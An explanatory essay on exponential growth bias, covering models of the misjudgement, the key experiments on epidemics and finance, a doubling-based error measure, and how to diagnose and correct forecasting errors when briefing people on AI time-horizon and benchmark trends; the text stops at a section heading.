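# Remedies for exponential growth bias and their use in communicating AI trends

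## What exponential growth bias is and how its size is measured

Exponential growth bias, sometimes called exponential growth neglect, is the tendency to underestimate compounding growth when judging it without calculation. The underestimates are often large. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so that each increase is larger than the last. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and epidemics and bacterial colonies do too for a while.

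The idea that people underestimate exponential growth is much older than the research on it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, retell the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The request sounds modest, but over 64 squares it comes to more than 18 quintillion grains.

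Psychologists and economists have studied the bias since the 1970s, mostly with questions about epidemics, interest and invented number series, and some have tried to correct it. Their remedies now also matter to policymakers who have to judge what trends in artificial intelligence (AI) imply, because some measures of AI progress have risen by a roughly constant percentage per period. A remedy that works for infections or loans may not help with AI trends, and testing it in either case requires a clear measure of the error.

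### A worked case

Suppose a quantity starts at 1,000 and grows by 26% a day for 30 days. Someone who judges it linearly takes 26% of the starting value, 260, and adds that amount every day. Over 30 days this adds 7,800, so their estimate is 8,800.

Under compounding, the first day also adds 260. The second day adds 26% of 1,260, the third adds 26% of about 1,588, and the daily increase keeps growing. After 30 days the quantity is about 1,026,000, roughly 117 times the linear answer. The gap is easy to miss early on, because on day 3 the linear answer is 1,780 and the correct one is 2,000.

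The general formula is

x(t) = x₀(1 + r)^t

where x₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate per period and t the number of periods. A description of growth as a percentage per period, such as "26% a day", is a growth-rate frame. A doubling-time frame describes the same growth by its doubling time, d, which is the time a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. To convert one into the other, set (1 + r)^d equal to 2 and take logarithms:

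d = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A quantity that grows 26% a day doubles every 0.693 / 0.231, or 3.0, days. Thirty days therefore contain ten doublings, which multiply the quantity by 1,024. Calculating 1.26 to the thirtieth power gives 1,026, and the small difference comes from rounding the doubling time. A reader who knows the doubling time can work out the growth without a calculator, but hardly anyone can calculate 1.26 to the thirtieth power without one.

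A third formula gives the time T at which the quantity reaches a fixed level X:

T = d · log₂(X / x₀)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the start and the threshold. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings, or about 30 days. The linear judge, adding 260 a day, would expect it to take 3,842 days, more than ten years. Underestimating a future amount and overestimating the time until a threshold are therefore the same mistake.

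None of these formulas shows that growth will continue. Schonger and Sele point out that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential have some limit, and that a logistic model, in which growth slows as the limit approaches, may fit better in the long run. Exponential growth bias concerns what a person concludes from a given rate of growth, so someone who compounds perfectly can still be wrong about the future if the rate changes.

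### Models of the misjudgement

Schonger and Sele describe the problem using what they call a belief function, the path a person believes a quantity follows over time. The person is accurate if this path matches the true one at every date. Models of the bias are proposals for the shape of the believed path.

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, two economists, use a single parameter in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (2015). With a constant growth rate, their model has a person believe that the quantity will multiply by

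(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt

If α is 1, the second term is zero and the person compounds correctly. If α is 0, the expression becomes 1 + rt, which is the linear judgement. Values in between describe someone who compounds part of the growth and adds the rest linearly.

For a person with α = 0.5 in the worked case, the compounded part is 1.13 to the thirtieth power, about 39.1, and the added part is 0.5 × 0.26 × 30, or 3.9. This person expects the quantity to multiply by 43 and answers 43,000. Although α = 0.5 is halfway between linear and correct, the answer is only about 4% of the true value, because compounding at half the rate produces far less than half the result.

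Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman had proposed a different model in *Exponential growth bias and household finance* (2009), in which a person perceives growth of (1 + r)^((1 − θ)t), where θ is the strength of the bias. When θ is 0, the judgement is correct. When θ is 0.5, the person answers as if only half the time had passed, which in the worked case means 15 days and an answer of about 32,000. At the far end of the scale, as θ approaches 1, the person perceives no growth at all rather than linear growth. The two models' parameters are not interchangeable, so anyone comparing estimates across studies has to check which model produced them.

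Both are as-if models in Schonger and Sele's sense. They try to predict what people believe or do, and a good fit is no evidence that anyone computes the formula in their head. The same low answer can have different causes. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separate arithmetic problems, where someone may know that growth compounds but cannot do the sum, from conceptual ones, where the person does not grasp the compounding. They gave participants tasks of graded complexity and measured how much participants would pay for help with the arithmetic. The amount was hardly related to how much the help would have benefited them. People who misjudge exponential growth often seem to be wrong about the cause of their error too. A single fitted parameter does not distinguish arithmetic problems from conceptual ones, although the difference matters a good deal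 for the choice of remedy.

### The 1975 experiment and its flaws

The experimental literature begins with *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed people the first part of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Unlike in the worked case, participants weren't told the growth rate and had to infer it from the series.

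Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people took account of only a small part of the exponent. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the result in a simple model. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, the participants' continuation multiplies by roughly e^(βb), apart from a further multiplier equal to 1 or slightly above it, and β was typically below 0.2. Participants applied a constant growth factor, but it was much too small. Wagenaar and Timmers infer from this that people make the mistake when they read the growth off the series, not when they carry it forward.

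For growth of 26% a day, b is 0.231. A β of 0.2 reduces that to 0.046, or perceived growth of 4.7% a day, so the person expects only 4 times the starting value after 30 days. That is less than half the linear answer of 8.8 times. Stango and Zinman define the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and the usual shorthand for it is "linear thinking", but some people estimate even less than linear growth would give. The broader definition in terms of underestimation includes them.

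Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that the 1975 experiment was seriously flawed because Wagenaar and Sagaria themselves underestimated exponential growth when they designed it. The flaw undermines their method and casts doubt on their numbers, but it doesn't refute their conclusion, since their own mistake is an example of the bias. Researchers continued to cite the 1975 paper, increasingly often, without noticing the flaw.

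Hamann's critique removes the reason to treat "β below 0.2" as a constant of human judgement, or to quote it in a briefing as the amount by which an audience will be wrong. The case for the bias still stands because it no longer rests on one experiment, though some of the follow-up work shares an author with the original and so gives weaker support than independent work would. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) presented decreasing series instead of rising ones. The error was considerably smaller for both numbers and graphs, and with numbers about a quarter of the participants gave the statistically correct answer. Answers also varied much more from person to person than with rising series. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that rising series are so hard that nearly everyone fails, so individual differences barely show.

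Better support comes from researchers who had no connection to the original work and used real data. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people in the United States for the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average answers formed a nearly straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average people underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

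The pattern in those answers matters as much as the average. Participants guessed too high over the first three days and too low later, so the curve of their answers had the wrong shape. A researcher who had asked only about those first days would have reported overestimation.

### Error in doublings

Studies report the bias in whatever unit suits them: a percentage shortfall, a fitted parameter, the share of people who guessed too low. A common unit makes the results easier to compare. The error in doublings is

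log₂(answer / correct value)

A negative score means the answer is too low, and a positive score means it is too high. An answer of half the correct value scores −1, and one of twice the correct value scores +1. The linear answer in the worked case scores log₂(8,800 / 1,026,000), which is −6.9.

The table applies the measure to each model above, using a quantity that starts at 1,000 and grows 26% a day for 30 days. The answers were calculated from the formulas, not taken from participants' responses.

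| Way of judging | Answer | Percentage error | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 1,026,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Levy and Tasoff, α = 0.5 | 43,000 | −95.8% | −4.6 |
| Stango and Zinman, θ = 0.5 | 32,000 | −96.9% | −5.0 |
| Linear | 8,800 | −99.1% | −6.9 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, β = 0.2 | 4,000 | −99.6% | −8.0 |

The largest of the four wrong answers is more than ten times the smallest, but their percentage errors are almost the same. The last column shows the difference. Percentage errors are also lopsided, because a guess can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high. As a result, a remedy that raises half the audience's guesses and leaves the other half's low can look strange or even harmful on a percentage scale.

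The error can also be expressed as a length of time, since each doubling of error puts the person one doubling time behind the process. In the worked case, 6.9 doublings at three days each make nearly 21 days, so the linear judge's answer for day 30 is the value that the quantity had already reached during day 10. This is probably the most useful translation for a briefing, because people who have no feeling for logarithms can still understand "three weeks behind".

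Measuring error in doublings also makes it harder for a few extreme answers to hide the errors of the rest. Suppose nine people answer the question with 8,800 and a tenth answers 10 million. Their mean answer is about 1,008,000, within 2% of the correct value, although none of the ten answers is close. The mean error in doublings is −5.9 and the median is −6.9, both of which show large underestimation. If researchers looked only at the mean answer, a remedy that produced a few very large overestimates could therefore appear to work. Because the error in doublings keeps its sign, researchers can count overshoots (estimates above the correct value after a remedy) separately from answers that remain too low.

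An error measured in doublings also depends on how much growth the question covers. The linear judge's estimate is 0.2 doublings too low after three days, 2.7 after fifteen and 6.9 after thirty, although he reasons the same way each time. In Stango and Zinman's model, the error equals exactly −θ times the number of doublings in the period. Two studies of people with the same bias can therefore find different errors just because one used a longer period, so any figure in doublings should come with the number of doublings the question covered. Not every published result can be converted to doublings. The 45.7% that Lammers and colleagues report, for example, should not be put straight into the formula, because it describes growth over five days rather than the final count.

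### Estimates, attitudes and decisions

A remedy may change a person's estimate of a future value, an attitude (such as support for a policy), or a decision (such as how much to borrow or whether to stay at home). Studies differ in which of these changes they count as success.

The link from estimate to decision is clearest in household finance, where Levy and Tasoff derive it from their model. A consumer in debt who underestimates how fast the debt will grow believes she is richer over her lifetime than she is, so under certain conditions she spends too much now. As the debt turns out larger than she expected, she repeatedly cuts her planned spending. A consumer with savings repeatedly raises hers. In both cases, behaviour looks inconsistent over time even though preferences never change. A better estimate should therefore produce a better decision in this setting, at least in theory.

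No such derivation exists for epidemics or public policy. Lammers and colleagues found that people who received help with their estimates also expressed more support for social distancing, but this attitude does not show that they stayed at home more. Greater support is also not necessarily an improvement, because it may be an overreaction, meaning a belief or decision that is stronger than the evidence for the trend justifies. A person can overreact without overshooting, for instance by estimating a trend correctly and then treating its continuation as certain.

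Knowing about the bias does not seem to protect people from it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked participants what they thought other participants would answer. Among those asked for a number of cases, 83% of the people who saw a growth rate and 91% of those who saw a doubling time expected others to underestimate it. Among those asked for a length of time, 66% expected others to overestimate it. They were right about the direction of the error, but the participants who estimated numbers of cases still made it themselves.

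### The time horizon of an AI model

Growth in time horizons is the AI trend that most resembles the tasks in these experiments. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If it is one hour, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in an hour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes these measurements and expresses their growth as a doubling time.

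The growth formulas apply directly to AI, but the error in doublings applies only partly. In an experiment there is a correct answer because the researcher fixes the growth rate, whereas with AI the rate is an estimate. If one analyst believes the horizon doubles every six months and another believes it doubles every eight, the first expects a sixteenfold increase over two years and the second an eightfold one. Their forecasts differ by one doubling, though both compounded correctly. To measure exponential growth bias about AI, researchers therefore have to give people a growth rate and ask what follows from it. A forecast that turns out too low is not evidence of the bias, since the forecaster may have expected the trend to slow.

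### The evidence base

Fewer experiments have tested remedies than one might expect for such a well-known bias. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, published the protocol for a systematic review of studies of the bias in epidemics. They searched five databases in January 2022, found 365 distinct records, read 50 articles in full and kept 11. The count is slightly unclear because they also describe the set as 11 experiments and one survey. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies in English and excluded work on the bias in other contexts, such as economics. One reviewer screened the studies in discussion with a colleague.

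Berg and colleagues ruled out a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in their methods and in what they measured. They planned a narrative synthesis instead, to be submitted to a journal in June 2023. There is therefore no pooled effect size to support a claim in a briefing such as "doubling times reduce the bias by so much". Each figure comes from one experiment, with its own question, growth rate and audience.

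Those audiences are also very different from the staff of a ministry or a research laboratory. Lammers and colleagues recruited members of the American public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* repeated part of their work with students from introductory political science courses, chosen because the bias seemed less likely to affect them. Students are only slightly closer to policymakers. Mathematical training may not remove the bias, since Berg and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it among people with an advanced education in mathematics. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the bias in expert audiences too, but researchers would need to ask them to learn whether they have it about AI, and how badly.

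## Finding out which error an audience makes about AI progress

A forecast of AI progress can be too low for four reasons. The forecaster may have miscalculated compound growth, assumed slower growth, distrusted the measurements or expected the trend to level off. Anyone preparing a briefing needs to know which reason applies, because practice in compounding won't help someone who already compounds well but expects slower growth.

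### Four ways to reach the same low answer

Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and horizons have been doubling every six months. If that continues, the horizon in two years will be 32 hours. Four officials all forecast 10 hours, which is 1.7 doublings below the trend.

One official adds 2 hours every six months, which is exponential growth bias. A second compounds correctly but assumes that the horizon doubles about every ten months. A third accepts the six-month doubling time but expects growth to stop after 14 months. The fourth thinks the tests overstate the models' abilities and puts the true starting point at 37.5 minutes, which also grows to 10 hours after four doublings.

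Only the official who adds instead of multiplying needs help with compounding, such as a doubling time or stepwise estimation. The one who assumes slower growth needs evidence about the rate. Someone who expects a plateau usually has a reason, perhaps a shortage of money or chips, so it is useful to discuss when that limit would start to matter. Someone who distrusts the measurement needs an explanation of how it works and how large its errors are, and preferably a second measure.

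A stepwise exercise with a six-month doubling time could still raise all four officials' estimates, because they might just adopt the briefer's rate. The briefer would then count four successes, even though three of the officials had already compounded correctly and only gave up their own view of the evidence. If that view was sound, the exercise would have made them overreact.

Such views can be sound. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 21 months of growth at one doubling every six months. It is also hard to refute an expectation of levelling off from the same data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fits four reasonable curves to METR's results.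 The curves match past results equally well but give very different forecasts.

### How forecasters explain their own misses

Some of these causes are visible in forecasts published with their reasoning. In an early 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher revisited a month-old forecast. When it was made, the best 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so the researcher raised the median forecast to 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a time horizon of about 12 hours, and the researcher now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The original forecast had compounded growth correctly, so the error was in the growth rate it assumed. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a confidence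 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd describes two mistakes in his own forecasting. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The first mistake is about the growth rate, and the second is close to exponential growth bias. One person can make both at once, and nobody could have told from the forecasts alone how much each contributed.

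Sometimes an error can be divided between the starting value and the growth rate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals expecting rapid progress, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, which was 0.93 doublings below the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a combined starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an old figure for OpenAI, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. That accounts for 0.45 doublings. The other 0.48 come from underestimating growth, since the median forecast implies a 3.4-fold increase from the survey's starting value and revenue actually rose about 4.8-fold. Many respondents wrote that they had assumed growth of two to three times a year. An annual growth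 rate hardly compounds over a single year, so exponential growth bias explains little or none of this miss. A briefing could easily repeat the survey's mistake of giving an outdated starting value.

Some respondents in the same survey showed distrust. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, but models reached 82%. Epoch AI interprets the written reasons as showing that many respondents expected companies to hold back high scores for fear of scrutiny. Others didn't extrapolate the trend and only remarked that the benchmark was hard.

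### The record on both sides

Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before. In contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021, they expected much lower scores on competition mathematics than models reached within a year. A larger tournament followed in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that then occurred on four AI measures, and domain experts gave 24.6%. One of these measures was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI systems achieved in July 2025.

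The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

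The table sets that forecast beside those from the 2025 survey.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
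| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | Epoch AI |

The LiveCodeBench result provides little evidence about compounding, though it looks dramatic. A score capped at 100% cannot keep growing at a constant rate. The test also had only 15 problems, according to a note below the Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together solved three. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems.

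Some forecasting errors don't involve a growth rate, because the forecasters had no data series to extrapolate. For example, Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, was about 2054. Todd thinks AI probably solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

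People sometimes overestimate AI progress too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75% on preliminary data. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that both also moved their expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Both model AI growth professionally, so their changes of mind are hard to explain as a failure to account for compounding.

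In Todd's rough overall scoring of the last 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many forecasts about the same period missed the same unexpected progress, so seven low forecasts are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be.

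The 2022 tournament is a better test of whether forecasters underestimate growth in general. The participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters (5 doublings too high) and 0.60 million from domain experts (5.9 doublings too high). If the forecasters had generally failed to compound growth, their answers would have been too low on both subjects, so their beliefs about each technology must have mattered a great deal.

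Even a forecast that explicitly calculates exponential growth can be too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by extrapolating the growth of computing power, and her estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts that estimate about twenty years too late, though it praises most of her premises. That judgement itself relies on newer forecasts.

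### A worked diagnosis

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one because the model has to succeed more often. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours.

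From 20 April to 31 December is 255 days, or 8.4 months. The forecast implies log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings in that time, or one every 7.1 months. This is close to METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, although growth since 2024 has been faster. The experts may therefore have compounded correctly but used the older, slower rate.

A person would also forecast 3.4 hours if they believed that horizons grow 15% a month, doubling about every five months, but added 15% of the starting value each month instead of compounding. One forecast is therefore not enough to tell whether someone is compounding correctly at a slow rate or adding linearly at a fast one. A second forecast over a longer period can help, because the two methods give increasingly different results.

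The panel made such a forecast and also estimated when a model would achieve 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more. The table shows when each group's year-end median would reach 8 hours if growth continued at the doubling time the median implies, and if it followed a straight line.

| Group | Year-end median | Implied doubling time | 8 hours if doubling continues | 8 hours on a straight line | Group's own median date |
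|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date fits either a straight line or a moderate slowdown. The experts' date, 2030, is later than a straight line would give, and the public's, 2037, is about eight years later than the straight-line date. Linear thinking alone does not produce dates that late. Many respondents may have expected growth to slow. They may also have answered the two questions without connecting them, and the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. Determining whether individuals contradicted themselves would require comparing each person's answers to both questions.

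A new result soon overtook the short forecast. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That suggests the assumed rate or the starting value was too low. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, and a panelist who shared that doubt had a reason to stay cautious.

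### Whether expertise protects against the bias

The most direct comparison of experts and laypeople comes from economics. In *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) ran four experiments in which people estimated an economy's total growth. When the growth rate was above 1%, both groups clearly underestimated the total, experts by less than laypeople. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference, which counts against carelessness as the explanation. Presenting the task as a financial investment improved the estimates slightly.

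According to figures quoted by Econlib (2009), an economics site, the correct total was 238.64%, and between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants answered too low. Only about 10 to 15% answered between half and twice the correct total, or from 119% to 477%. The correct total matches growth of 5% a year for 25 years. If that was the question, adding 5% for each year would have given 125%, which is within that range. About three quarters of participants would then have guessed less than 125%.

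The Econlib blogger thinks such low answers support his view that non-economists are pessimistic about the economy. If he is right, people answer low because of that pessimism, not because they miscalculate. The small improvement in the investment version fits either explanation, since people may be both more hopeful about investments and more used to calculating their returns.

We can only infer how large the error would be in an audience judging AI, because knowing economics is different from knowing AI, and officials and legislators may be neither economists nor AI researchers. AI experts also disagree about the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different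 conclusions about timelines.

### Questions that separate the causes

A short questionnaire before a briefing can separate the causes by holding one factor constant at a time. The example wording below uses a 2-hour horizon, but a real questionnaire should use the latest measurement.

1. An AI model's time horizon is 2 hours. Assume that it grows by 12% every month for two years. Without calculating, what will it be then?
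2. By what percentage a month do you actually expect the best time horizon to grow over the next two years? If you expect the rate to change, when and why?
3. What do you expect the best time horizon to be in two years?
4. How accurate do you think the figure of 2 hours is, and if it doubled, what would that tell you about AI's usefulness in your own field?

The correct answer to question 1 is about 30 hours, while someone who adds 12% of the starting value every month gets 7.8 hours. The question gives a growth rate because a doubling time might help people with the compounding and so hide the bias it is meant to detect. Any reported error should be accompanied by the number of doublings in the period, which is 3.9 here. Asking people whether they are good at such estimates would not replace the question, because Cordes and colleagues found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy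 of their intuitive judgements.

Questions 2 and 3 measure different things. The Berlin School of Economics' *The Secret to Predicting Investment Decisions Is in the Question Itself* describes a study by Haan, Sun, Weinhardt and Weizsäcker of more than 3,000 people. Forecasts of the stock market's total change over ten years were more pessimistic than forecasts of its average annual growth. They were also much better predictors of how people invested, with coefficients about twice as large. If AI audiences behave similarly, which is untested, an official could name a high growth rate and still act on a much lower estimate of total growth.

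Written reasons matter most for questions 2 and 4, where a number alone could hide a plateau or a doubt about the tests. Experts will supply reasons if asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they wrote more than 460,000 words of them in the first three surveys of the Institute's panel. Conditional questions can also probe trust. METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted AI's later effects, assuming that certain evaluation results had occurred. An official whose expectations barely change when a hypothetical time horizon becomes ten times longer probably doubts that the measure matters, and teaching them about compounding won't remove that doubt.

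The 12% in question 1 may influence the rate people give in question 2. If the audience is large enough, half can answer the questions about their own expectations first, and comparing the two halves would show any influence. Everyone should also see the same wording. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift estimates of when AGI will arrive by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

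Suppose an official expects steady growth of 6% a month, trusts the data, and forecasts 4.9 hours in two years. Growth of 6% a month compounds to 8.1 hours, so her forecast is 0.7 doublings too low for the rate she expects. A briefer who expects 12% a month would forecast 30 hours, another 1.9 doublings higher. Correcting her compounding would raise her forecast to 8.1 hours, and the remaining gap is a disagreement about the growth rate that only evidence can settle.

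## Stating a doubling time and the date a threshold is reached

Two changes in wording may be enough to help someone who adds where they should multiply, without a lesson in compounding. One is to give a doubling time instead of a percentage, and the other is to ask when a quantity will reach a certain level instead of how large it will become. Someone giving a briefing can make either change in one sentence. Most of the evidence for both comes from a single experiment, which Schonger and Sele ran in Switzerland at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and published in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*.

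### The Swiss experiment

The experiment took place online on 25 and 26 March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its universities and non-essential shops. The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities in subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *Intuition and exponential growth*, which reanalyses the answers of about half of them, gives a median age of 23 and lists law, medicine and architecture as the most common subjects. Schonger and Sele describe the participants as the kind of people who might one day hold elected office or become judges.

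All participants read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day, doubling every three days, and reach about a million after 30 days. Hand-washing, social distancing and similar measures would slow growth to 9% a day, doubling cases every eight days, and there would be about 13,000 after 30 days. Participants estimated how far the disease would spread at each rate and how much the measures would achieve. About half answered the question about the measures first, and the rest answered it last.

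Schonger and Sele randomly assigned each participant to one of four frames. Participants saw either growth rates or doubling times, and they estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until the country had a million cases. They agreed not to use a calculator and received a fixed fee of 10 Swiss francs, so cheating would not have increased their pay. The answer box was blank and showed no unit, so it gave no hint of the correct answer's size.

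In the table, "underestimating" means giving too low a number of cases, too long a time to one million cases, or too small a benefit.

| | Growth rate, cases | Doubling time, cases | Growth rate, time | Doubling time, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth: share underestimating | 90% | 67% | 42% | 21% |
| Fast growth: median answer | 15,000 | 256,000 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Fast growth: correct answer | 999,253 | 997,376 | 30 days | 30 days |
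| Slow growth: share underestimating | 65% | 41% | 54% | 28% |
| Slow growth: median answer | 5,000 | 15,000 | 90 days | 80 days |
| Slow growth: correct answer | 12,923 | 13,105 | 80 days | 80 days |
| Benefit of measures: share underestimating | 94% | 87% | 44% | 36% |
| Benefit of measures: median answer | 8,600 | 82,000 | 60 days | 50 days |
| Benefit of measures: correct answer | 986,330 | 984,271 | 50 days | 50 days |

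When participants estimated the number of cases after ten doublings of fast growth, the median answer was 6.1 doublings too low for those who saw growth rates and 2.0 doublings too low for those who saw doubling times. At three days per doubling, that put the median participant 18 days behind the epidemic with a growth rate and 6 days behind with a doubling time. This is a large improvement for a small change in wording, but two thirds of the participants who saw doubling times still guessed too low, and the median answer among all who saw them was about a quarter of the correct number.

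Asking for a time instead of asking about cases helped more than showing doubling times instead of growth rates. When participants were asked for a time, the median answer was correct whether they saw growth rates or doubling times. Among those who saw growth rates, asking for a time lowered the share who underestimated growth by 48 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37 to 59). Among those asked about cases, showing doubling times lowered it by 24 points (13 to 34). Both changes together lowered it by 70 points (61 to 79). Each group had more than 100 people, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

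The results for slow growth are less clear. When participants were given growth rates, asking for a time instead of a number of cases lowered the share of underestimates by only 11 percentage points, and the confidence interval just includes zero. One likely reason is that the two questions covered different amounts of growth. Thirty days of slow growth is 3.7 doublings, but growing from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings at any speed. Participants who estimated a time did slightly better than those who estimated cases, even though they had to think through almost three times as many doublings.

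### Why the wording makes a difference

A doubling time replaces thirty multiplications by 1.26 with ten doublings, which most adults can do in their heads if they are patient. Rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times gives 256,000, the median answer, so some participants may have lost count or stopped early. The match could also be a coincidence, since the experiment did not record how participants got their answers.

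A doubling time also states how fast a quantity is growing, which the phrase "grows exponentially" does not. Schonger and Sele list the belief that exponential growth is always very fast as a common misconception, and a dangerous one because people who hold it may fail to recognise exponential growth in its slow early stages. Stating a doubling time, such as "doubles every eight days", corrects that belief.

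Dates are also easier to estimate because the time to a threshold depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so doubling the threshold adds only one doubling time. In the Swiss scenario, the country reaches one million cases after 30 days, two million after 33 and ten million after 40. Someone with only a vague sense of how large the epidemic will become can still come close to the right date.

The logarithm is only part of the explanation. Someone who assumed strictly linear growth would expect the millionth case only after more than ten years. Even when given a growth rate, the median participant answered 30 days, so most participants cannot have been adding a fixed number of cases every day.

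The answers suggest that participants had no fixed expectation of how the epidemic would grow, and that the question they were asked changed how they thought about it. Anyone who expects fewer than a million cases on day 30 should also expect the millionth case to come after day 30. Schonger and Sele assigned participants to frames at random, so roughly the same share should have underestimated growth on both questions. But among participants who saw growth rates, 90% underestimated the number of cases, while only 42% overestimated the time.

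A policymaker who gives the right date might therefore still greatly underestimate the amount a few minutes later. Schonger and Sele never asked the same person for both, so their experiment cannot rule this out. Participants who estimated the time also learned from the question that the epidemic would reach a million cases, which was more than many of those who estimated cases imagined. The correct answer was about a month, a natural guess for someone with no idea. Some of the improvement may have come from these hints rather than from a better understanding of compounding.

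### Converting a growth rate

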